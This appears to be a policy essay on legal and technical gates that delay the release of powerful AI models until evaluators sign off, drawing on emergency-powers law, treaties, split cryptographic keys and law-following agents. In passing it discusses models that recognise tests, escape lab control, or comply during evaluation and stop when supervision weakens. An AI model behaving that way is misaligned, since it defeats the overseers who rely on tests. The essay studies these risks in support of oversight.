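Skipping the test makes the state 3 points safer in the mild case and 3 points less safe in the severe case. The premise that a breach improves the chance of survival therefore holds only in the mild case, although the rival is equally close in both. Her intelligence officers can help her estimate the 5, but she needs the evaluators to tell her whether the other number is 2 or 8, and she is proposing to stop them before they find out.

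Suppose she thinks the mild and severe cases equally likely. Skipping the test then raises the chance of losing control by 5 points on average, which cancels the gain, so she has no reason to prefer skipping the test to running it. Now suppose one week of testing would reveal which case she is in but reduce her advantage in the race by half a point. In the mild case, she releases the model after that week, and the state is 2.5 points safer than if she had waited the full two months. In the severe case, she waits the full two months. On average, the state is 1.25 points safer than if she had either skipped the test or committed to all of it from the start.

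Losing the race may also be less bad than assumed in the table. If a defeated state kept its independence half the time, skipping the test would save only 2.5 points, and in the mild case skipping would be only slightly better than testing.

These calculations assume that the test is informative and the danger is real. If the model can recognize the test, she learns little from it and loses two months for almost nothing. If the model is too weak to threaten the state, whoever controls it, the second risk is close to zero. The gate is then like any other limit on a useful weapon, and the survival argument against it is strong again.

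### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

President Trump argued against slowing AI development in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), when asked whether he would support slowing AI over safety fears, his one-word reason for not doing so was "China".

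Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called that same month for the industry to "pace the frontier", but he accepted part of Trump's reasoning. According to The News International, he thinks the United States can slow down only to the extent that China won't catch up. Amodei has an interest in the matter because his company competes for the lead. Still, his concession matters because he wants more caution.

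A state in a rivalry for survival has some good reason to resist a legal release gate. If it falls behind a hostile rival, it may have no chance to recover, and a rule that binds only one of them gives the other time to gain ground. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could later use some of it for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives him some support, since a longer lead allows more safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and that an American government with a lead would want to use it for safety.

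Amodei's condition is more a reason to limit the length of a test than a reason not to have one. A country with a six-month lead can wait two months for an evaluation and still deploy first. It cannot if its lead is two months or less, as the intelligence officers report in the two-month case.

A release gate also need not make a country fall behind in AI development, because it delays only a model's use outside the laboratory. Meanwhile, the company can train the next model and use the finished one in its own research. The country does lose two months of military and commercial use, which is a real loss if the rival is about to attack but a much smaller one if the contest will last ten years. Restricting only outside use also makes the gate less effective for safety, because a model can escape control inside the laboratory that built it.

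### What China has reason to do

The claim that a state in a rivalry for survival must not delay assumes that China is racing and would not test its own models. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that believes its survival depends on winning. But neither this evidence nor China's declared strategy rules out a secret programme.

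Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium. The institute pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambition does not mean its government has a war plan, although the American race also began with companies.

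Chinese developers paid little public attention to safety until recently. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent. By December 2026 she saw a change. Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek had paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot had reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest model. Officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government safety framework released in September had added loss of control to its list of risks.

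Thorbecke is a columnist giving her opinion. Most of her examples are voluntary steps by companies, and none is a rule that would make the Chinese army wait. Her better argument is that the Communist Party is preoccupied with keeping control, so it has little reason to let autonomous machines act unchecked if they might threaten its power. That motive would remain even if every agreement with Washington collapsed, because a party that lost control of its AI would suffer whether or not the Americans had been careful.

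Mistrust makes it hard for either government to act on what they have in common. The News International reports that Chinese state media accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook". In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says China is reluctant to discuss either safety or limits on chip exports because Americans link the two. Amodei supports those limits. They may lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for tests, but they may also make China less willing to talk about testing.

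Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in late 2026. According to Thorbecke, China said in its account that AI should always be under human control, and Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An American leader who heard that China was two months from deploying a powerful model would still not know whether China planned to spend any of that time testing it.

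## Gates that no one may lawfully waive

A head of government who cannot find out what her rival plans will want to be free to act on a guess. A legislature could deny her that freedom in advance by passing a release gate with no waiver power, so that any release before the evaluator's signed report is a breach. It could also require a technical lock that prevents anyone from running the model outside the laboratory until several independent people agree. She could still break the statute, but she could not bypass a working lock without those people's agreement.

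### The case for leaving the waiver out

Officials who have an emergency clause tend to use it. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend basic rights and take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it 136 times in six years, sometimes for economic decrees. Germany also had attempted coups and hyperinflation in those years, so it is unclear from the count how often Ebert would have acted without the clause. But with it, he could act without breaking the law or persuading parliament first.

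Leaving out the waiver also makes a breach easier to recognise. Suppose the law allows secret waivers, and an engineer sees the ministry using an untested model. She can't tell whether this is a crime or whether a waiver has made it lawful. If she thinks the two equally likely, she has little reason to risk prison by speaking out. If the law allows no waivers, the missing release signature is enough to show her, and anyone she tells, that the ministry has broken the law.

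### Strict and accommodating views of emergency

Lawyers have long argued about whether limits on government should loosen in a crisis. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule 2003) describes two main positions. On the accommodation view, constitutional rules should relax in an emergency so that the executive can act forcefully, and judges should defer to it more than usual. On the strict view, the rules stay the same in an emergency.

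The strict view is more flexible than it sounds, because many constitutional rules already involve weighing competing interests. An American court may ask whether the government has a "compelling interest" in a measure, and in wartime the answer will more often be yes. A gate that forbids release before a signature and allows no waiver gives judges nothing to weigh, so it is more rigid than the strict view requires.

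Defenders of strict rules argue that emergencies work like a ratchet, because the executive gains power in each crisis and never gives all of it back. They also argue that frightened people support unwise measures and so need rules that slow them down. Posner and Vermeule reject both arguments. They find no mechanism that would let executive power rise but stop it from falling, and they think long-term changes in technology and population better explain its growth. They accept that officials panic, but find little evidence that laws can control the panic or make people choose as they would when calm.

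Their point about panic is a serious problem for a gate that exists only in statute, because a frightened legislature can change the statute. In February 1972 a court in Northern Ireland ruled that British soldiers had lacked the legal power to order a crowd to disperse. Within hours the British Parliament had passed an Act declaring that the soldiers had had the power all along. If the head of government in the two-month case has a majority that shares her fear, she can get an amendment just as fast. Leaving out the waiver moves the power to release a model early from her to the legislature, and having to win a vote makes it harder for her to act alone or in secret.

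If she can't get the votes and still believes the country is in danger, she may break the law. Madison and Hamilton thought that such a breach would also weaken the rule for later, lesser emergencies. Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, doubts that breaches often have this effect. He points out that no president since Lincoln, including Bush after September 2001, has tried to suspend habeas corpus alone. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. A dissenting judge warned that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon", but later lawyers repudiated the decision.

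Bradley's evidence is stronger for rules that courts enforce than for rules that government lawyers mostly interpret alone. He discusses the American air strikes on Libya in 2011. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, limits how long a president can keep forces in "hostilities" without approval from Congress. Obama administration lawyers argued that the Libyan operation did not count as hostilities, relying partly on earlier administrations' narrow readings of the word. Bradley doubts that citing such precedents gives presidents much more freedom in practice. But a gate with no waiver seems especially vulnerable to this sort of argument, because a government can lawfully release a blocked system only by redefining "deployment". The next government could then use the same definition without an emergency.

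### Break the rule, then ask

As an alternative, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 keeping the rule as it is and accepting that officials may sometimes have to break it to prevent a catastrophe. An official who does so must openly admit that she acted outside the law. The public, directly or through its representatives, then approves her action or makes her answer for it.

In the two-month case, the head of government would order the release, tell parliament that she had broken the law, and ask for its approval. If parliament refused, she might lose office, stand trial, or have to compensate anyone the model had harmed.

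Gross agrees with the accommodation view that ordinary rules will not always be adequate in an extreme crisis. But he fears that stretching the law to permit emergency measures will make them seem normal over time. If the official admits to a breach, nobody has to pretend that the law allowed it, so the law can stay the same. The proposal requires her to be honest about what she did and unsure whether the public will forgive her.

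The earlier figures show how this could work. The head of government gains 30 points from releasing early and loses 50 if parliament turns against her. If she has good reasons and sees a 70 per cent chance of approval, her expected punishment is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, so she breaks the rule and confesses. If her reasons are poor and she sees only a 20 per cent chance of approval, her expected punishment is 0.8 × 50 = 40 points, so she waits. The gate stops only the weak cases, provided parliament can tell them from the strong ones.

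She may also be able to hide the release. Suppose that, when her reasons are good, she sees a 20 per cent chance that someone will discover a hidden release, and that discovery would certainly bring the full 50-point punishment. Hiding the release then has an expected punishment of 10 points, compared with 15 for confessing, so she hides it. She confesses only if she puts the chance of discovery above 30 per cent. Gross's arrangement therefore needs engineers who speak up and evaluators who report to parliament as much as any other gate does.

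Bradley also thinks it may be unrealistic to expect officials to admit that they broke the law. He writes that Lincoln and Roosevelt regretted the circumstances that made them stretch the law but felt nothing like moral regret about their actions. Expecting an admission makes more sense for torture, because many people want an absolute ban on it even though they can imagine a case in which they would break the ban. But hardly anybody thinks that a president could never properly seize a steel mill. Releasing an untested model is closer to seizing a steel mill, since the gate forbids it as a precaution and many untested models would turn out to be harmless. A leader who is confident in her model will probably look for a lawful excuse before she considers admitting that she broke the law.

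Even if she confesses, parliament may forgive her too easily. In 1863 the US Congress passed a law protecting officers from legal action over wartime arrests and other violations of private rights. *The Indemnity Act of 1863*, a study of that law, calls such protection the "inevitable sequel" to suspending habeas corpus. If officials can count on this protection, the threat of punishment does little to deter them.

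Israel tried something similar for interrogations. In September 1999 its Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical force on suspects, even to find a bomb. But it left open the possibility that an interrogator who used force could plead necessity if prosecuted. Over the next two decades, people filed more than a thousand complaints against interrogators, and none led to a prosecution. The arrangement differed from Gross's, because the interrogators did not confess in public and it was officials who decided not to charge them. Still, it suggests that a ban can remain in force while the threat of punishment disappears.

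Parliament would also be judging the decision to release after seeing how it turned out. In the severe case described earlier, skipping the test left an 11 per cent chance of losing control of the model. A leader who took that risk would keep control 89 times out of 100, and each time she could tell parliament that the evaluators had worried about nothing. Parliament would need to know what she knew on the day of release, so she would have to preserve the unfinished test results and hand them over.

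### The landmine ban in a war for survival

Ukraine's dispute over anti-personnel mines tests an absolute rule in a war for survival. Members of the Ottawa Convention, in force since 1999, promise never to use, make, acquire or stockpile these mines "under any circumstances". A member can leave on six months' notice in peacetime. But if it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict", under Article 20(3) as quoted in JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025).

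Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, left by this route in 2025 (Humanity & Inclusion, *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty*, 2025). They gave notice between June and August and were not at war, so their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

Ukraine had ratified the convention in 2005 and had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but under Article 20(3) the withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended, so his government asked parliament to suspend the convention instead. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that 299 deputies voted for a suspension lasting until Russia's aggression had completely stopped. The United Nations' notice to other governments, *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5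 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), records Ukraine's decision to suspend the convention as of 17 July.

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine moves to exit landmine treaty* reported that the government's bill relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article allows a state to withdraw from a treaty in narrow circumstances, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The government claimed a legal ground for leaving and did not admit to breaking the law. According to the foreign ministry statement quoted in Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, Russia's mass use of mines had given it an "asymmetric advantage", and the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself. Russia has never joined the Ottawa Convention, so this was a real case of a rival that did not keep an equal rule.

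The legal argument is weak. The Ottawa Convention's drafters foresaw that a member at war might want to leave, because they wrote a clause about it. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* adds that Ukraine cannot rely on Russia's conduct as a breach, since Russia was never a party. Even if Russia had been a party, the law of treaties does not let a state use another's breach to escape humanitarian protections.

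Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) urged the other members to make clear at their December meeting that the convention does not permit suspensions. They did so, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, and Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that formally objected. But the members can do little to enforce their view beyond asking for explanations and sending fact-finding missions. Norway objected but remained one of Ukraine's main military donors. For a government fighting an invasion, such objections do little harm compared with any military advantage it expects from the mines.

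Nobody can say with confidence how far the ban restrained Ukraine. In 2022 rockets apparently fired by Ukrainian forces scattered banned mines over the occupied city of Izium, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) described Ukraine as the first state to refuse its obligations under the convention during a war, but cited a lack of information about any use by Ukraine.

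Ukraine acted in public but, contrary to Gross's model, claimed a legal right to do so. The groups JURIST cites fear that other states will now suspend humanitarian treaties in wartime too. The five neighbours' withdrawals suggest a different danger. The convention has no exit during a war, so a state that expects war has a reason to leave beforehand. Similarly, a legislature that sees a crisis coming might repeal an absolute gate in advance, and then nobody would have to test any model, even one the government was in no hurry to release.

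The states that left the absolute ban on anti-personnel mines remained party to the 1996 version of an older agreement, which allows the mines under conditions. Armies must either fence and mark their minefields or use mines that disarm themselves.

### Splitting the key

A technical lock is meant to hold even when the government, parliament and the public all want to skip the test. A developer could encrypt a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. It could then split the key so that several people have to cooperate to unlock the weights.

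In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several holders. In a simplified example, the key is 7, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder receives a different point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and read off the 7, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. By using curves instead of a straight line, the designer can require three or more holders.

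The number of consents required affects how well the lock resists pressure and how often it blocks a release by accident. Suppose each of five holders has a 30 per cent chance of giving in if the head of government demands an early release, and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable when the model has passed and everyone wants it released.

| Consents needed | Chance of an early release under pressure | Chance that a tested model stays locked |
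|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.2% | 23% |
| Any three | 16% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that each holder decides independently. In a rivalry for survival, the holders might all read the same intelligence report and believe it. If they always gave in or held out together, the chance of an early release would be 30 per cent however many consents the lock required.

It also matters whether the state can give the holders orders. A government might choose the head of the evaluation agency, a judge and the company's chief executive, but all three are subject to its laws. It can dismiss the agency head, and parliament can pass an Act to replace the judge or compel the company. But this takes time, and a lock only has to hold until the evaluation is finished. If the government wants a release within two months and needs ten weeks to replace the judge, the judge is an effective barrier.

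A foreign keyholder is harder to compel. From 1959 to 1963 Britain operated sixty American-built Thor nuclear missiles. Launching one required a British officer's key and an American officer's key, and the British government had no authority over the American. Even in the middle of the Cold War, Britain accepted missiles that its prime minister could not launch without American consent. But it also had bombers carrying British nuclear weapons that required no American key, so the arrangement restricted only its use of the Thor missiles.

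Chips could serve as a lock too, because large models need many specialised processors to run. A manufacturer could design chips that need regular permission to keep running certain models. Most countries buy such chips from abroad, so the permission would come from a foreign company, or from the government with power over that company. This might well bind a small country, though through a foreign power rather than its own law. It would bind the United States much less, since Nvidia and other leading chip designers are American.

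A lock can also block a release that the country needs. Suppose a rival is shutting down the country's power stations, and the untested model is the only tool that can find the flaw in time. Or suppose an attack has killed three of the keyholders. Under a default-closed lock, the model stays unavailable while the damage spreads. Drafters could add an emergency override, but whoever held it would in effect have a waiver. A government that expects the lock to block the model in an emergency also has a strong reason to keep a second model outside the scheme.

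### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a restraint inside the AI system itself. It covers AI agents, which can do computer tasks as competently as human experts. In high-stakes settings such as government, it argues, developers should build agents that serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), calls for verifying that agents will do this before they receive government power.

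The proposal matters for a gate because an engineer can stop a breach at once by refusing to copy the model. If an AI agent does her job and follows every order, that obstacle is gone. An agent that refuses to proceed without the evaluator's signature would restore it.

An older agent that had already passed its own evaluation would have to do the checking. The new model cannot check itself, because the gate exists to find out whether it behaves as its developers intended. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can make even tested agents keep obeying the law. An agent might appear to comply during evaluation and stop complying when supervision weakens.

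Whoever trains the agent, or tells it what the law is, could open this kind of gate, and the government may be able to give orders to both. Suppose the government's lawyers declare that a "field trial" is not deployment. If the agent must accept their reading, the head of government can obtain a waiver from her own legal office, but if the agent may reject it, a machine can overrule an elected government on what a statute means. The agent could refer the dispute to a court, but its refusal would then depend on a judge and on whether the government waits for the ruling.

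An AI agent's mistake could also spread further than a human's. If one officer wrongly refuses a lawful order during an attack, another can carry it out, but a thousand copies of the same agent may all refuse. To avoid this, developers might limit refusal to clear violations, and a release before the report is signed would be one of the easiest violations to define.

### When the impossibility is real

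If the gate is only a statute, the head of government can still order a breach or ask parliament to amend the law on the first morning of the two-month case. She fails only if people whose cooperation she needs refuse. The lack of a lawful waiver helps mainly by making it clear to them that they would be agreeing to break the law or change it.

Early release is impossible in practice only while she needs the consent of someone who will not give it and whom she cannot replace or compel before the test ends. She must also have no other usable copy of the model and no comparable model outside the lock. These conditions are easiest to meet when the evaluation is short and the country depends on foreign suppliers. They are hardest to meet in the United States, where the government has legal power over many of the leading chip designers and AI companies and could commission a second model from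 one of those companies.

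## Gates that can be waived only slowly

A legislature that cannot prevent early release can still slow it. In this design, the law lets the head of government waive the gate but attaches a time-based condition to the waiver. The law can require a waiting period between her signature and the release. It can let the ministry start at once but require the legislature to keep approving the waiver by larger and larger majorities. Or it can make the waiver expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

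A waiting period has to be shorter than the evaluation. If the test takes two months, a waiver that takes effect after 60 days frees the head of government at about the time the evaluators finish. Expiry and rising vote requirements only work on a model the state can still switch off. If the company has published the model's files, copies will still be running all over the world when the waiver lapses.

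### What a delay is for

A delay gives frightened people time to calm down. Posner and Vermeule doubted that laws can control panic, but a waiting period can work even if everyone panics on the first day, as long as some of them change their minds in time to stop the release.

The delay also gives intelligence officers time to find out whether an alarm is false. Suppose that over the years they raise ten alarms about a rival, four of them false, and that they can expose half of the false ones within 30 days. A leader who would have released an untested model ten times now waives the gate eight times, each a month later. By then the evaluators will have finished half of their work, which may be enough to find the worst faults.

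The delay also gives coalition partners time to threaten to leave, and an ally time to offer a model that has already passed the gate. The rival can use the time as well. A public 30-day countdown lets the rival know when the new model will arrive, and it may hurry to act before then.

A slow waiver also gives a leader less reason to break the law than an absolute gate does. In the earlier example, the head of government broke the rule because she would gain 30 points and expected to lose only 20 in punishment. If a lawful waiver would give her the model after 30 days, and the remaining half of her head start is worth half the points, she can gain 15 points legally. Breaking the law would then gain her only 15 more, which is less than the expected punishment of 20, so she signs the waiver and waits.

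### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004) worked out the best-known version of the rising threshold in *The Emergency Constitution*. He was writing about emergency powers after a terrorist attack, chiefly the power to detain suspects on thin evidence. He would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or at most two weeks if it is not. After that, the emergency ends unless the legislature votes to continue it, and each renewal needs more votes than the last.

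| Support needed in the legislature | Ackerman's schedule | A version for an eight-week test |
|---|---|---|
| None | First week | First 3 days |
| A majority | Next 2 to 3 months | To the end of week 2 |
| 60 per cent | Next 2 months | Weeks 3 and 4 |
| 70 per cent | Next 2 months | Weeks 5 and 6 |
| 80 per cent | From then on | Weeks 7 and 8 |

The last column is an invented, faster adaptation of Ackerman's schedule. A gate would need something like it, because under Ackerman's schedule a leader needs no more than a bare majority for the first two or three months, and by then a two-month evaluation is over. Under the faster schedule, a head of government with 52 of 100 seats needs 8 opposition votes in week three and 28 in week seven.

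Under Ackerman's rising threshold, an emergency would eventually end even if legislators voted 79 to 21 to extend it. He expects the threshold to change behaviour well before the last vote. An executive who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use emergency powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, while the public is afraid, and later say that they have supported it twice and that enough is enough.

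Ackerman's inspiration was the Roman Republic, where a dictator held emergency powers for no more than six months and the consul who appointed him could not appoint himself. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and Ackerman says none overstayed. Some of them served in wars for the city's survival. Fabius Maximus took office in 217 BC, after Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army, and stepped down after six months although Hannibal was still in Italy. This is some of the better evidence that a time limit can hold in a rivalry for survival. But Rome gave up little by keeping the limit, because the consuls who took over could go on fighting, and Roman nobles expected to take turns in office. In 82 BC Sulla, who had just won a civil war, took the same title with no time limit.

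Ackerman himself raised two of the most damaging objections to his proposal. He concedes that the rising threshold tempts the executive to hide its mistakes, since it will need more votes next time. His remedy is to give the opposition control of the committees that oversee the emergency. He also designed the scheme for threats that do not endanger the state. Terrorism, he writes, frightens people badly but does not threaten the existence of an established Western democracy, so they need reassurance, and support for the emergency should fall as they calm down. A rival state with a powerful model, by contrast, will still be there at the fourth vote and may be stronger.

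In their reply, *The anti-emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Patrick Gudridge attacked the idea that a constitution should contain gaps in which officials take steps to save the nation. Balkinization (2023), a blog on constitutional law, raises the more practical difficulty that emergencies seldom start suddenly or end neatly, so there is no obvious moment to switch special powers on or off. This is less of a problem for a gate, because a waiver is signed on a definite date, whatever the rival is doing.

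### Notice periods in two treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. His government kept to it until then. The Pentagon had already put off tests that might have violated the treaty, and builders broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska two days after it ended.

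So the six-month notice period did bind a superpower, but it required very little of the United States. The first interceptor went into its silo only in 2004, and Bush did not think Russia was about to attack. The wait did not change his mind about withdrawing. The two governments used it to manage the consequences, and in May 2002 Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a new treaty cutting the number of deployed warheads.

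North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a case of survival, since its government feared an American attack. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which North Korea gave on 12 March 1993. American diplomats used the time to negotiate. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal took effect, North Korea suspended it, and the following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

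Then, on 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving after all, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty does not address pausing a notice period for nearly ten years, and its members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Only North Korea decided for itself how to count its notice period, but both treaties, unlike the landmine ban, allow a state to leave in wartime.

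### Emergencies that expire every year

American presidents gain extra powers under many statutes when they declare a national emergency. Becky Little recounts for the broadcaster History that a Senate committee in the 1970s found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that, under the Act, a declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal.

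Presidents routinely renew national emergencies. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (24 June 2026) lists at least 44 that presidents had renewed in the previous twelve months. Twelve of those were more than twenty years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis.

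In September 2026 Trump extended the national emergency that Bush had declared three days after the September 11 attacks, on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues". Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the financial sanctions that Bush introduced a few days later. Nobody decided that they should be permanent, she writes, but letting them lapse was "unthinkable". An army that had spent a year building its plans around an untested model would probably find it just as unthinkable to let its waiver lapse.

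Some emergencies have expired. According to the Brennan Center's list, one concerning Iran lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Another, over Russian uranium, expired in 2013, a year after a new declaration had covered the same property. These cases suggest that expiry mainly ends emergencies that a president has forgotten or no longer needs.

Congress can also end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

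Requiring a legislative vote doesn't necessarily make renewal harder. Israel's state of emergency has lasted since the country was founded in 1948, though parliament has to renew it every year by a simple majority. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative study of such regimes, finds that renewal there has become routine. Some of those votes may have been justified, since Israel has fought many wars in that time. The American city council described in Mondaq's *The Local In The Global* has no such justification. Its charter requires two readings before a measure takes effect, unless two-thirds of members declare an emergency. Members do this at virtually every session the writer has watched, for matters such as outdoor drinking areas. This is one resident's account of one city, but it shows that a fixed supermajority requirement can become a formality when everyone finds the delay a nuisance.

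### Sixty days in Iran

The War Powers Resolution sets a stricter deadline, under which the fighting is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. A president who sends forces into hostilities has to withdraw them within 60 days of the date when a report to Congress is due, unless Congress authorises the fighting. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to leave safely.

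The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the 60-day limit expired on 1 May with no authorisation. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Days earlier his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had suggested that the clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire, Axios reported. In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, Anderson (2026) finds it hard to accept that the hostilities had ended, because the navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on a ship on 19 April, and the law also covers situations in which fighting is imminent.

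In July the ceasefire collapsed. Trump notified Congress of what was officially a new war, which gave him another 60 days, according to Suderman (2026), in *Tariff Man*. Earlier presidents had also split up their operations to restart the 60-day clock. Anderson cites Joe Biden's series of strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, though he thinks those were easier to present as separate operations.

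Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, reports that both chambers of Congress passed a resolution against the Iran war on 23 June and that Trump ignored it. The White House disputed that such a resolution, which never goes to the president for signature, could bind him. A later resolution failed in the Senate 48 to 51 on 19 November, even though Trump's party had just done badly in the elections. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, adds that the incoming Democratic majority will still be too small to override a veto.

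Anderson nevertheless thinks the clock has some effect. Like the Spartans who called Lysander a vice-admiral, Trump's government tried to look as if it was obeying. It also needs Congress for money, and a missed deadline gives members of the president's own party a respectable reason to oppose him. Senator Susan Collins changed her vote in April for that reason. Another Republican did so in September, after the second 60 days had run out, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). These votes are evidence that the clock matters, but they did not end the war, and nobody knows whether the clock contributed to the April ceasefire. Iran was also far less of a threat to America's existence than the rival in the two-month case, so the clock failed under less pressure than a release gate might face.

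Another time limit did expire in 2026, but it made little difference. After the Supreme Court struck down most of his tariffs, Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff under a law that limits such measures to 150 days. When the period ended in July, he bypassed the limit by imposing tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on some 60 economies under a different section of the same Act, on the ground that they did too little about forced labour. Richardson (2026), in *July 26, 2026*, quotes the law professor Barry Appleton, who says this section lets a president impose a permanent tariff without going to Congress.

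A gate's drafters could close some of these routes. They could start the clock on the date of the signature, which is easier to check than the end of hostilities, and state that nothing pauses it. A ministry could still restart the clock, as a new war would, by retraining its model slightly, renaming it and asking for a fresh waiver. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a waiver for a similar model as a renewal of the old one.

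### Thirty or sixty days against the American lead

Whether a country can accept a delay without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a low of four. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate from computing power alone that China should be about 13 months behind.

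| Estimate of the lead | Share used by 30 days | Share used by 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's lowest gap) | 25% | 49% |
| 6.5 months (test scores) | 15% | 30% |
| 6 to 9 months (Sacks) | 11–16% | 22–33% |
| 13 months (computing power alone) | 8% | 15% |

These figures measure different things. Test scores leave out models that a company or an army keeps to itself, and a developer can train a model to do well on well-known tests. The 13 months are a prediction of where China would be if chips were all that mattered. Sacks was arguing for speed. None of the estimates measures how soon either army could put a model to use, which is what the head of government cares about most. Still, by every estimate, the United States could wait 60 days and remain ahead.

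How much of its lead the United States loses also depends on whether the law delays release or development. Suppose the lead over China is 200 days and each new American model has to wait 60 days for release while its developer carries on with the next one. Every model comes out 60 days late, so the lead in released models falls to 140 days and stays there. If the law instead stops development for 60 days before each new model, the lead falls to 140 days with the first model, 80 with the second and 20 with the third, and China overtakes with the fourth. This example overstates the difference a little, because a company that releases later also earns later and has less to spend on its next model.

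Delaying a release may also delay the rival somewhat. Chinese developers send American models millions of questions and train their own models to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this closes roughly half of the gap. Outsiders can't distill a model before its release, so a delay also postpones the copying. This applies only to public releases, because a rival can't question a model that runs solely inside a ministry.

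In the two-month case, though, a 30-day waiting period halves the head start and a 60-day one removes it.

### When the clock runs out

If the deadline passes and nobody has acted, a default-open rule lets the untested model keep running, while a default-closed rule switches it off. In a legislature of 100 members who all vote, the head of government needs very different numbers of supporters under the two rules to keep her waiver in force.

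| What the law provides at the deadline | Supporters she needs |
|---|---|
| The waiver continues unless members end it, and she can veto their decision | 34 |
| The waiver continues unless a majority ends it | 50 |
| The waiver lapses unless a majority renews it | 51 |
| The waiver lapses unless 80 per cent renew it | 80 |

The first row assumes that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes, as it does in the United States. The two middle rows differ mainly in what happens if there is no vote, which matters because many legislators would rather not go on record about a frightening question. Without a vote, the model keeps running under the second row and stops under the third.

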